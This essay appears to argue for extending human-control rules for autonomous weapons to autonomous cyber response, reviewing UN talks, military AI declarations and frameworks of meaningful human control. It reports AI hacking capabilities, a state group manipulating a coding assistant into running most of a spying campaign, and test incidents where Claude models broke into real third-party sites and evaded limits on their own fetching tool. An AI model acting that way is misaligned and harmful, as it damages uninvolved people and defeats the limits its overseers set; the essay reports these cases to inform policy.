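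AI was more prominent in July 2026, and a few speakers mentioned autonomy. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on threats, Greece warned about the misuse of "autonomous cyber tools". Canada said the most advanced AI models had shown unprecedented abilities to find software flaws by themselves, write exploits and coordinate multi-stage attacks. Both described dangers that states should defend against.

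The ICRC came closer to addressing states' own conduct. It said that states and other groups were building AI into their cyber operations, and it was concerned about indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. It called for practical measures to protect civilians but did not propose human approval as one of them. China wanted new norms on AI and cybersecurity, including some kind of barrier for the most advanced models, but its statement did not address who should approve a cyber operation either.

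### Vignard's finding nine years later

Vignard reported in 2017 that almost nobody took part in both sets of talks, and that two ideas prominent in Geneva, meaningful human control and the weapons legal review, were absent from the cyber groups. This may be partly because the cyber groups admitted no outsiders, while campaigners and outside experts could attend the Geneva meetings. Campaigners had also helped to put autonomous weapons on the international agenda, but had shown little interest in the military side of cyber.

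Those two ideas are still missing. Neither appears in the 2025 report, although it has a whole chapter on international law.

It is harder to tell whether the participants still differ, because nobody appears to have repeated Vignard's comparison. Every UN member can now take part in the cyber talks, so the governments in Geneva also have seats in New York, though they may send different officials. The ICRC speaks in both places, but other outside groups still have trouble getting into the cyber talks. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the new forum's plenaries. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

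Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who chairs the Global Mechanism, also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees this as a chance to connect the cyber and AI communities, which have worked separately. But the connection is unlikely to bring the debate on autonomous weapons into the cyber talks, because the Dialogue covers only non-military AI. The separation that Vignard described has probably weakened, but this has not yet changed what states agree on.

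### Disagreement over humanitarian law

In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, much of the case for human control comes from humanitarian law. Supporters of human control think a person should make the judgments about targets and civilian harm that the law requires. Delegates to the cyber talks cannot easily use this argument because they have not agreed on how that law applies to cyber operations.

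The 2017 expert group's talks broke down mainly over international law. In 2020, commenting on a draft report of the first working group, Russia said that applying humanitarian law fully and automatically to cyberspace in peacetime was potentially dangerous, and that information technologies did not currently fit the definition of a weapon. In Geneva in 2017, however, Russia had listed cyber weapons among the things to which criteria for human control would probably apply. These positions let Russia resist new rules in Geneva and the extension of existing law in the cyber talks, though they do not strictly contradict each other.

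The 2021 expert group reached a compromise. It noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, called for further study of how and when the law's principles apply to cyber operations, and added that recalling these principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. The 2025 report repeats this without explaining how the principles apply.

The assurance about not legitimising conflict reflects another difficulty, which is that some governments dislike any text that seems to accept cyber warfare as normal. Cuba, for example, complained in July 2026 about the growing militarization of cyberspace. A norm that states should have a person approve their cyber counterattacks would imply that states may sometimes launch such attacks.

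Even full agreement on humanitarian law would not cover autonomous cyber responses in peacetime. Delegates would need another basis for requiring human approval, such as respect for sovereignty or the danger of starting a conflict by mistake. States already worried in the 2025 report that the spread of hacking tools could cause "unintentional escalation", and the same worry applies to software that might hit the wrong country's server.

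### Old norms or new ones

Brazil told the July session that the norms had lasted because their drafters focused "on actions rather than on specific technologies". This is a good argument against a norm written for AI. If disabling a hospital's network is irresponsible, it should not matter whether a person or a program did it. A rule that names a particular technology may also soon be out of date. Israel also wanted the forum's approach to threats to stay technologically neutral.

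But a rule on human approval need not name any technology. It could apply to a few lines of hand-written code as well as to an advanced AI model, because the concern is that nobody checked the target. Brazil's point helps explain why the norms do not mention autonomy, but it is not a strong reason to keep autonomy out. Brazil was open to new norms as well as better use of the old ones, as long as everyone agreed.

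Many other governments, including the Pacific island states, South Korea and Botswana, want to put the existing norms into practice first. Tonga objected that drafting new language took time away from applying what states had already agreed. The United States opposed binding agreements and told delegates not to go "searching for gaps that do not exist".

NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia stressed the need for legally binding agreements and that Cuba also wanted a treaty. Iran wanted additional voluntary norms, but the subjects it listed were data security, the accountability of private companies and the use of technology for sanctions, not autonomy.

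A proposal on autonomy would face the same dispute. The United States could treat it as an unnecessary new rule, while Russia might ask for a treaty instead, and either country could block it. Delegates can fail to agree even on much smaller matters. At a meeting in March 2026, they did not settle the agenda for the plenary sessions or who would run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

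Another objection, from New Zealand and Israel, was that the forum should avoid duplicating other international work on AI. New Zealand thought the forum should concentrate on understanding what AI means for cybersecurity. Autonomous cyber response would fit that focus, but a delegation that wanted to avoid the subject could say it belonged in a forum on military AI.

### Forums on military AI

Three sets of texts deal with military AI in general, and all are broad enough to include cyber tools.

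The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration's description of AI includes software that works only digitally, and it describes autonomy as operating without further human intervention after activation. An AI tool that counterattacks over a network fits both descriptions, though a simple script might not count as AI.

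States that endorse the declaration agree to steps such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials of military AI with high-consequence applications. They should also test their systems rigorously and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. These measures resemble those in the Pentagon's directive, which the department had reissued with its cyber exclusion a month before the declaration's launch. The United States was therefore asking other governments to accept safeguards for AI-driven cyber tools even though its own weapons directive excluded those tools, but it could say that other American policies provided the safeguards. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require a person to approve each action.

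The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that covers AI across military affairs. It calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force. Its terms are broad enough to include cyber operations, but a government could argue that disabling a rented server is not a use of force and so requires only the vaguer "involvement". Support had fallen by the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

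The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with 159 states in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, which would cover an AI cyber tool from design to use. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, especially on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which clearly include cyber operations. But the resolution is not binding and contains no rule on human approval. A further resolution in 2025 arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026.

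### Where states could take up autonomous cyber response

The General Assembly would be the easiest place to start because it decides by vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could stop it from asking every government when software may act against a foreign computer without human approval. The answers would not bind any state, but they would show how far states agree. Delegates who work on military AI may know little about how attackers relay their traffic. These delegates might also decide that the subject belongs to the Global Mechanism, just as cyber delegates might send it to them.

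Supporters of the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts could act without waiting for every country, for example by agreeing that autonomous cyber responses are a high-consequence use that needs oversight by senior officials. But Russia and China would probably stay out, and the United States might too, so the agreement would not cover some of the states whose cyber operations matter most.

The Geneva talks are a poor fit because they cover only armed conflict and need every party's consent. The Global Mechanism is the best place for a rule that applies in peacetime, and states could raise autonomy there without proposing a new norm. Delegates are still working on a voluntary checklist of practical actions for carrying out the eleven existing norms. The EU, the Pacific island states and South Korea want to develop the checklist further. Under the norm about considering all relevant information,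 it could advise states to have a person find out what a foreign computer does before disabling it.

This advice would make better use of a directory the talks have already produced, which lists officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. The UN has run it since May 2024, and its secretariat tests the contacts every six months. A person who stops to check a server could contact officials in the country where it is located, but software that acts in under a second would finish before anyone answered.

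The resulting rule would be very weak, since it would only be optional advice on how to follow a voluntary norm. Even this would need consensus. Iran wants talks on the checklist to proceed alongside a formal process for writing additional norms, so it could delay the checklist to get that process. The United States might also be reluctant to discuss who approves its cyber operations, since its main policy on the subject is classified.

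Governments could start discussing autonomy less formally in the thematic group on security challenges. The group can hear from outside experts, and its members do not have to agree on a text before they discuss a problem. France has already asked for the thematic groups to look more closely at how the norms apply to AI, which would give any government an opening to ask about software that strikes back automatically.

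## Whether the reasons for treating cyber separately hold

A good reason for treating cyber tools differently from drones and missiles may justify only separate rules for cyber tools, not the absence of any rule on what they may decide without a human. If the reason fails altogether, the same rules should cover both.

Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, find it peculiar that lawyers discuss cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately, since the two subjects share much of their technology, law and strategy. Even the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recognises that worms can act alone but does not examine the legal consequences. Liivoja and Väljataga also note that cyber tools naturally tend towards autonomy, because programmers set their actions in advance.

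### Cyber operations rarely kill

The case for human control of weapons is largely about killing. Many people think a machine should not decide who dies, and nobody can undo a death. Most cyber operations copy information or temporarily interrupt a service, and public reports link very few deaths to them. A cyber operation can also be the more humane choice. If software can switch off a radar for an hour, a commander does not have to bomb it and kill its crew, so heavy rules on the software might lead to more bombing.

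The usual counterexamples are Stuxnet and NotPetya. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site. Liivoja and Väljataga write that the malware needed a person's help to get into the plant's systems but then worked without real-time instructions from its makers. They call it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what counts as a weapon.

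Stuxnet's makers had also limited it carefully. It infected about 100,000 computers, more than half of them in Iran, but it sabotaged equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors. Its makers also programmed it with a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading.

NotPetya had no comparable limits. According to the American and British governments, Russia's military released it in June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it then spread by itself through company networks, scrambling data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. The shipping company Maersk, one of the victims outside Ukraine, reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

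Neither program is known to have killed anyone, so they do not refute the claim that cyber operations rarely kill. But they show how much damage software can do without killing, and NotPetya shows that calling such damage "reversible" can be misleading. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut had kept one server in Ghana offline, which preserved a copy of essential data. The attackers could not have known whether a given victim would have a surviving copy.

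The argument also depends on rules on autonomy being only about killing, but the Pentagon's directive covers even jammers. Officials could write light rules for a tool that briefly disables a server and stricter ones for a tool that can wreck machinery or spread by itself. The fact that cyber operations rarely kill is therefore a reason to write separate rules based on likely effects, not to exclude them. The argument is stronger in Geneva, where the mandate covers only lethal weapons, but even there it does not justify leaving out software that can make a turbine fly apart.

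### Defence has to be fast

An attack can spread through a network before anyone has read the first alert, so the attacker may have finished before the defender gets approval to respond. An official who had to approve hundreds of responses an hour would also soon stop checking them. Militaries accepted automatic missile defences for much the same reasons.

A recent test suggests how quickly attackers may soon move. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes how the American contractor Booz Allen had AI models attack unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They got from a break-in at the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

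Governments are already acting on the argument from speed. Several are developing cyber tools that can operate without real-time human intervention, mainly to respond to attacks, according to *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*. Australia is investing in such tools, as *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes.

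But the urgent task is usually to protect the defender's own network, and software can do that by blocking traffic and isolating infected machines. A rule requiring human approval for action against foreign computers would not slow these measures down, because neither is an autonomous cyber response. Shutting down a server abroad is usually less urgent and may not help for long, because attackers can switch to another server.

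In some cases, speed is a real argument for letting software act abroad. A flood of traffic can fill a ministry's internet connection before the ministry's own filters have any effect, although its internet provider can often discard the traffic upstream. Isolating a machine can be dangerous if it helps to run a power grid. And if one foreign server is directing destructive software on thousands of networks, shutting it down may protect victims who have no good defences. These cases are a small part of what the Pentagon's exclusion covers.

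Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. Vignard gives the example of two online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook, normally less than $40, to more than $23 million. Each program was following its rules correctly, and the price kept rising until a person noticed.

Two states' automatic defences could react to each other in a similar way, each treating the other's counterattack as a new attack. Vignard calls this a "flash conflict" and warns that someone could trigger one on purpose. A third party might do so by routing an attack on one state through the other's computers.

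So the need for speed is a good reason to exclude blocking and isolation from rules on autonomous weapons. For action abroad, it supports at most a separate rule with quicker approval for a few urgent cases. The directive already makes a similar exception for supervised missile defences.

### Code is hard to define, count and inspect

Arms control has often depended on counting objects such as missiles, but anyone can copy a program any number of times and send it across the world in seconds. Vignard thinks a list of forbidden code would be out of date before states could agree on it. A state that declared its zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, would make them worthless. Inspectors might be unable to tell military code from other code, and few governments or companies would let them examine their systems.

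Some practical evidence supports this view. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, tried to limit the spread of intrusion software. According to Vignard, their controls unintentionally hampered legitimate research into security flaws.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans or limits cyber tools, but a weaker one for treating *autonomous* cyber tools separately, because software is also what makes physical weapons autonomous. Inspectors could count a state's drones without learning how many of them can choose their own targets, and a software update could change that number after the inspection. If the drones use neural networks, even their makers may struggle to explain why one of them chose a particular target. Vignard adds that a system may go on learning after deployment, so it may later behave differently from the version that testers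 approved.

Physical weapons are easier to control in one respect, because a limit on the number of drones restricts how much damage they can do even if nobody can inspect their software. Cyber tools cannot be limited this way because they can be copied. A thief can take a copy while the owner keeps the original. In 2017 hackers leaked EternalBlue, an exploit they had stolen from an American government agency. Criminals and governments could then use it, and it helped the WannaCry ransomware and NotPetya spread.

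How much inspection matters depends on the type of rule. Anderson (2016) explains in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* that proposals for autonomous weapons range from a complete ban to the legal reviews that states already carry out. A ban on possession is hard to trust without inspections. But states conduct their own legal reviews and could apply a rule on human approval in the same way. Much of the law of war already works like this. For example, no inspector checks in advance that another country's pilots will verify their targets.

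The problem is smaller still for a national policy, because the Pentagon can read its own code and keep a list of its own tools. Its July 2026 testing instruction also defines the code it covers well enough for practical purposes.

Legal scholarship on analogies helps to show how closely the rules for autonomous weapons and cyber operations should match. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) compares an autonomous weapon to an ordinary weapon, a combatant, a child soldier and an animal used in war, and argues that each of these comparisons misrepresents legally important features. Lawmakers therefore cannot simply apply rules made for something else to autonomous weapons, and need to write additional law.

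Crootof's argument is about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to copying drone rules into a cyber policy. A limit on the area that a munition may search, for example, does not transfer easily to a network. But she also objects to analogies that treat an autonomous weapon as a single physical object, because they make it harder to imagine how the technology might develop. This objection counts against assuming that software cannot be an autonomous weapon.

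Code is hard to count and inspect, which supports separate rules on the spread of cyber tools but not separate principles for their use. A state can require a person to approve certain decisions whether the software is in a drone or on a server.

### Cyber would sink the Geneva talks

The members of the Pentagon's 2012 working group feared that including cyber would leave them with no policy at all, and diplomats in Geneva have even more reason to worry. The parties weakened the mandate for their talks in November 2026, apparently without anyone having proposed to cover cyber operations. A narrow agreement on machines that kill people could do more good than a broader one that Russia or the United States blocks. The Geneva experts may therefore have been sensible not to take up the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, which Liivoja and Väljataga criticize them for having "studiously avoided".

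Events support this argument for separation more than any other, though only indirectly. Nobody has tested the prediction that a proposal on cyber would wreck the talks, but it is reasonable.

But this argument is only about the Geneva talks, and it does not show that autonomous cyber tools are safe or that existing rules are adequate. It has little force for US policy, because the Pentagon does not need Russia's consent and could issue a separate cyber policy without revising its directive.

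The argument also doesn't show that the UN cyber talks should avoid the subject. Delegates to those talks can at least mention autonomy without disrupting them. Liivoja and Väljataga cite the chair's summary of an informal meeting in December 2019, which noted that autonomous features could make technology much less predictable and so cause "anxiety and mistrust". The talks continued afterwards, though little came of the point.

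Leaving cyber out of the Geneva text also carries a risk. If states agree on a description of autonomous weapons that mentions only machines, a government could later cite it as evidence that they had considered software and decided against regulating it. Diplomats could reduce this risk by adding a sentence saying that the text does not affect the rules for autonomous cyber operations. Some parties might object even to that, but it would be much easier to negotiate than a definition of a cyber weapon. Because the Geneva talks are weak, states have good reason to negotiate rules for cyber somewhere else rather than leave it without any.

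### Autonomous attacks were once hypothetical

In 2012 officials could reasonably say that nobody had seen software plan and carry out a whole break-in by itself, and that rules written for hypothetical technology often don't fit the technology that arrives. This was a fair reason to wait, but never a very good reason to treat cyber differently, since many of the weapons that diplomats began discussing in 2014 were hypothetical too.

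Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's 2016 contest, found and fixed flaws without help, but only in software written for the contest and run on a simplified operating system. When it competed against teams of human hackers later that week, it came last. According to Vignard, its developers soon had a Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software.

By September 2025, attackers were using AI to do most of the work in real operations. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* describes a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Anthropic's coding assistant into carrying out about 80–90% of the campaign without direct human control. People still chose the targets, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

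In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the task would take people around 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The simulated network was weakly defended, and AISI warned that real networks often have active defenders and security tools that it lacked.

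AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike earlier tests, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

Zorz (2026) describes the design of the cyber range in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company's corporate, management and research systems each had separate accounts and permissions. Administrators worked from a dedicated machine, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on its computers. The AI model started from a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login details for the network. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to take control of the research systems by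 recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber test, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

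| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools instead of relying only on existing hacking tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer.

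Zorz lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. No person or AI system was watching the network and responding to intrusions. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error in a router also let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer machines. The network was small and did not use the cloud services on which most organisations rely. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models.

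These limits matter a great deal for judging whether the models could break into a particular bank, but less for the argument about rules, which only needs the ability to be real. AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

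Zero Energy did not test whether a model can choose a suitable target. AISI told the models which network to attack, and that network contained no hospitals or bystanders' computers. There is also no confirmed public case of a government's software counterattacking abroad without human approval. Such a counterattack may still be hypothetical, but models have already shown the skill needed to break into a defended computer.

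### AI agents have attacked the wrong targets

Evidence about choosing targets comes from tests that went wrong. In one, a company asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional business, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). When the model could not reach the business, it searched the internet, found a real website with the same name and broke into it using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

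This was one of four such incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude read in the test's instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party.

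Such behaviour also occurred without false instructions. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Milder cases have occurred outside hacking tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes Claude acting in unintended ways on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own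 tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of these models was a military tool, and the incidents do not show how often a carefully built one would fail. The rates also differ enormously. Nine runs out of 43 is alarming, but when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to hacking, it found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic also says its newer models are much less likely to disregard possible harm to real systems.

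But an autonomous cyber response could easily go wrong in the same ways. It would have to decide whose computer it had found while an attacker tried to mislead it. A list of permitted networks would help only if the software could not get around it, and Claude got around the limits on its fetching tool. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the July break-ins, but those safeguards stop a model from hacking, so a government could hardly use them in a tool it had built for that purpose.

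Simpler software carries less of this risk. If a hand-written script cannot reach the address its programmer gave it, it normally stops with an error message and does not look for another company with the same name. The need for supervision therefore depends on how freely a system can choose its next step as well as how much damage it can do, which is also true of drones.

The claim that autonomous attack is hypothetical no longer justifies the exclusion, and the newer evidence favours some shared rules for weapons and cyber operations. Drones and hacking agents both need realistic tests that include deception, and limits they cannot change themselves. A rule like the directive's duty to break off or consult an operator would have required Claude Opus 4.7 to stop when it could not reach the fictional business.

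## Whether meaningful human control can be applied to autonomous cyber response

Requiring software to stop and ask a person about an unfamiliar computer would be one form of human control. Diplomats, campaigners and lawyers have spent more than a decade working out what else human control should involve, nearly always with drones, missiles and mines in mind. At a UN conference in 2014, Hanne Eggen Røislien of the Norwegian Cyber Defence Academy tried to connect the idea with cyber operations. She warned that the concepts were so intangible that "we do not quite know what we are actually talking about", according to the text of her talk in openDemocracy's *Thoughts on autonomous weapons systems and meaningful human control of cyber*. The idea has since been worked out in more detail, so we can check which parts of it would work for software.

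### Five versions of human control

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. The group starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

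Article 36 derives four elements of meaningful human control from these premises. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the result they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person should make a timely judgment and be able to intervene in time. Both the commander and the people who produce and maintain the system should be accountable.

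Article 36 applies all this to each "attack", which may involve several strikes on several objects, so it does not call for a person to approve every shot. But it wants each attack to be limited in space and time. It worries that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers a whole campaign.

Two Dutch-based philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start instead from theories of moral responsibility. They set two conditions:

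- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really looking for snow in the background. It gave good answers while tracking the wrong thing.
- **Tracing.** It has to be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

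A human in the loop is not necessary for a system to meet both conditions and does not guarantee that it meets either one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also note that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals.

The third version is the most practical. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) report on a joint project by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. For them, the central problem is that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. They propose limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human supervision with the ability to intervene. Together these should give users reasonable certainty about the effects and let them exercise their own judgment in each attack.

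The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser. It concerns people's judgment about using force, not their control over the machine, although the directive adds more concrete duties. The GGE on LAWS combined the two ideas in its December 2025 rolling text, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its suggested measures include limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements.

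Nobody wrote these five versions for cyber operations, but the ICRC has applied its own view to such operations. It holds that when armed forces use AI in attacks, "whether as part of physical or cyber-weapon systems", combatants must still be able to make the judgments that the law requires. Jensen (2020) quotes this in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* and disagrees. He argues that the law requires an analysis of the target and the likely harm but does not require a human to do it, and that software may one day do it as well as a human or better. He adds that states have never agreed that the law requires human judgment.

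If Jensen is right, states may choose to require human control but have no existing duty to do so. But the dispute matters less for autonomous cyber response than for drones, because cyber response will usually happen in peacetime. The case for human control then depends mainly on the danger of hitting the wrong computer or starting a conflict by mistake, and each element of control can fairly be judged by whether it reduces those dangers.

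### Choosing the target

Autonomous weapons recognise their targets by physical characteristics such as heat, weight, speed or radio signals. Boulanin and colleagues call this set of characteristics a target profile and treat a narrow profile as an important form of control. They consider a profile risky if civilians also use the kind of object it describes, or if that object's legal protection can change quickly.

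Both risks are normal for servers. One machine may host websites for hundreds of customers, one of whom is an attacker. A profile based on hostile traffic also has a more basic fault, because it describes what a computer is sending, not what the computer is or who controls it. A Harpy that homes in on a radar's signal has at least found a radar, but software that follows an attack to its apparent source may have found only a relay. As in the wolf and snow example, the software could score well in tests where attackers used their own servers, then fail when they relayed traffic through somebody else's.

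A better cyber counterpart would be a narrow description of both the target and the permitted action. Stuxnet's makers managed to describe the target narrowly. The ministry's software might look for the specific program directing an attack, and have permission to stop that program but not to shut down the server. Other customers on a shared server would then keep their service.

The software usually has to get inside a server to find out what is running on it. An official would have to either approve the entry first or allow the software to enter any server that seemed to be attacking. The second option would give up much of the control that the narrow description was meant to provide.

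International law makes choosing a target even harder. A state can justify an otherwise unlawful response as a countermeasure only if it is responding to another state's breach of international law. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Marta Stroppa argues that software currently seems unable to determine whether an operation is such a breach, whether a state is responsible for it, or what response would be proportionate. She thinks states could cautiously use autonomous tools for retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts. Disabling a foreign server would not count as retorsion if it broke international law.

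Human control over the choice of target can work for software if a person has already identified the computer and the program on it, but not if all anyone knows is an address.

### Limits of place

Article 36 argues that, other things being equal, users have less control over a weapon that operates across a larger area, because they know less about what it will meet there. The kind of area also matters, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land.

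The reasoning behind geographical limits still applies on a network, even though distance means almost nothing there. Control depends on how many computers the software can reach and how much its users know about them. Acting on one unknown rented server may be riskier than acting on a hundred identical machines that analysts have studied, much as using a weapon is riskier in a crowded street than on the open sea. A list of permitted computers, with a cap on their number and a ban on the software copying itself, can therefore serve the same purpose as a geographical limit.

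Such a list needs constant updating because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, and a permitted address may belong to a different business next week. Code that spreads is harder to confine, because each copy has to check for itself whether it is still within bounds, and every copy will share any mistake in that check. Software that stays on a permitted machine can still cause damage elsewhere if other systems depend on that machine.

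Militaries can sometimes adapt the environment to the weapon, for example by declaring an exclusion zone for civilian ships or putting fences and warning signs around a minefield. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of control. It has almost no cyber counterpart, because a government cannot clear civilian users off a foreign server.

The ministry can arrange only its own network as it likes. It can set out honey pots there, which are decoy files that attract intruders and reveal their methods. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, lists these among the precautions states should take where feasible. They are useful, but they give a defender control only over its own network, not over one it may later attack.

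### Limits of time

Time limits are the easiest limits to carry over from weapons to cyber operations. The longer a weapon runs, the less control people have over it, because people and objects move, commanders change their minds, and information goes out of date. The same is true of software, and a programmer can write an expiry date into the code, as Stuxnet's makers did.

But a short time limit restricts software less than it restricts a munition. A newer version of the Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a description that Jensen quotes, but it can hit only one radar. Software could disable thousands of servers in a minute. For software, the rolling text's limit on the number of engagements therefore matters more than its limit on duration.

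The timing of activation also matters. A Harpy crew normally launches during a war, against a known enemy. The ministry might switch on its software months before any attack, without knowing who the attacker would be. In that respect, the software would be more like a minefield.

The group Article 36 argues that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment. A standing order to disable any server that attacks the ministry this year would put an unlimited number of responses under one approval. The group warned against stretching the meaning of "attack" in this way. Under its reasoning, an official would have to switch the software on after learning that an attack was under way, for perhaps an hour and against that attack only. This would delay the response somewhat, but blocking and isolation could continue automatically until the official decided.

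### Predictable effects

Gunners know roughly how far the fragments of a shell will fly. Article 36 argues that users of any weapon need this kind of knowledge, and the rolling text would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Article 36 also argues that predictability depends less on the technology alone than on how it interacts with its surroundings, which is especially relevant to code. Even if a ten-line script is completely predictable, nobody can predict its result on a server without knowing what that server does.

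Defenders could test each permitted action on a copy of the target machine, if they knew what that machine was. They could also rank the actions by how much harm each would do if the machine turned out to be important. Pausing one program is usually safer than shutting down the whole machine, and wiping its disk is worse than either.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) develop a similar idea in *SecODD*. They borrow from the rules for self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in conditions they have been approved for. They would permit autonomous cyber defence only when its actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and "reconstructable from evidence". To make actions recoverable, they call for rollback playbooks, prepared steps for undoing what the software has done.

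Rollback is realistic in the setting Kang and colleagues have in mind, a security centre that defends its own organisation. If the software isolates the wrong machine, the staff can reconnect it. The ministry cannot count on doing the same abroad. It may lose access when the foreign server restarts, and even if it restores the server within an hour, it cannot undo the hour a city spent without water.

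Margulies would require a state to help repair any damage its response causes, including in third countries, where feasible, for example by supplying a software fix. This duty is sensible, but a government that wants to hide its role in an operation is unlikely to offer a fix.

Defenders can predict the software's effects on computers they have studied. For any other computer, control would mean limiting the software to actions that would be tolerable whatever the computer was used for, and there may be very few such actions.

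### Understanding the situation

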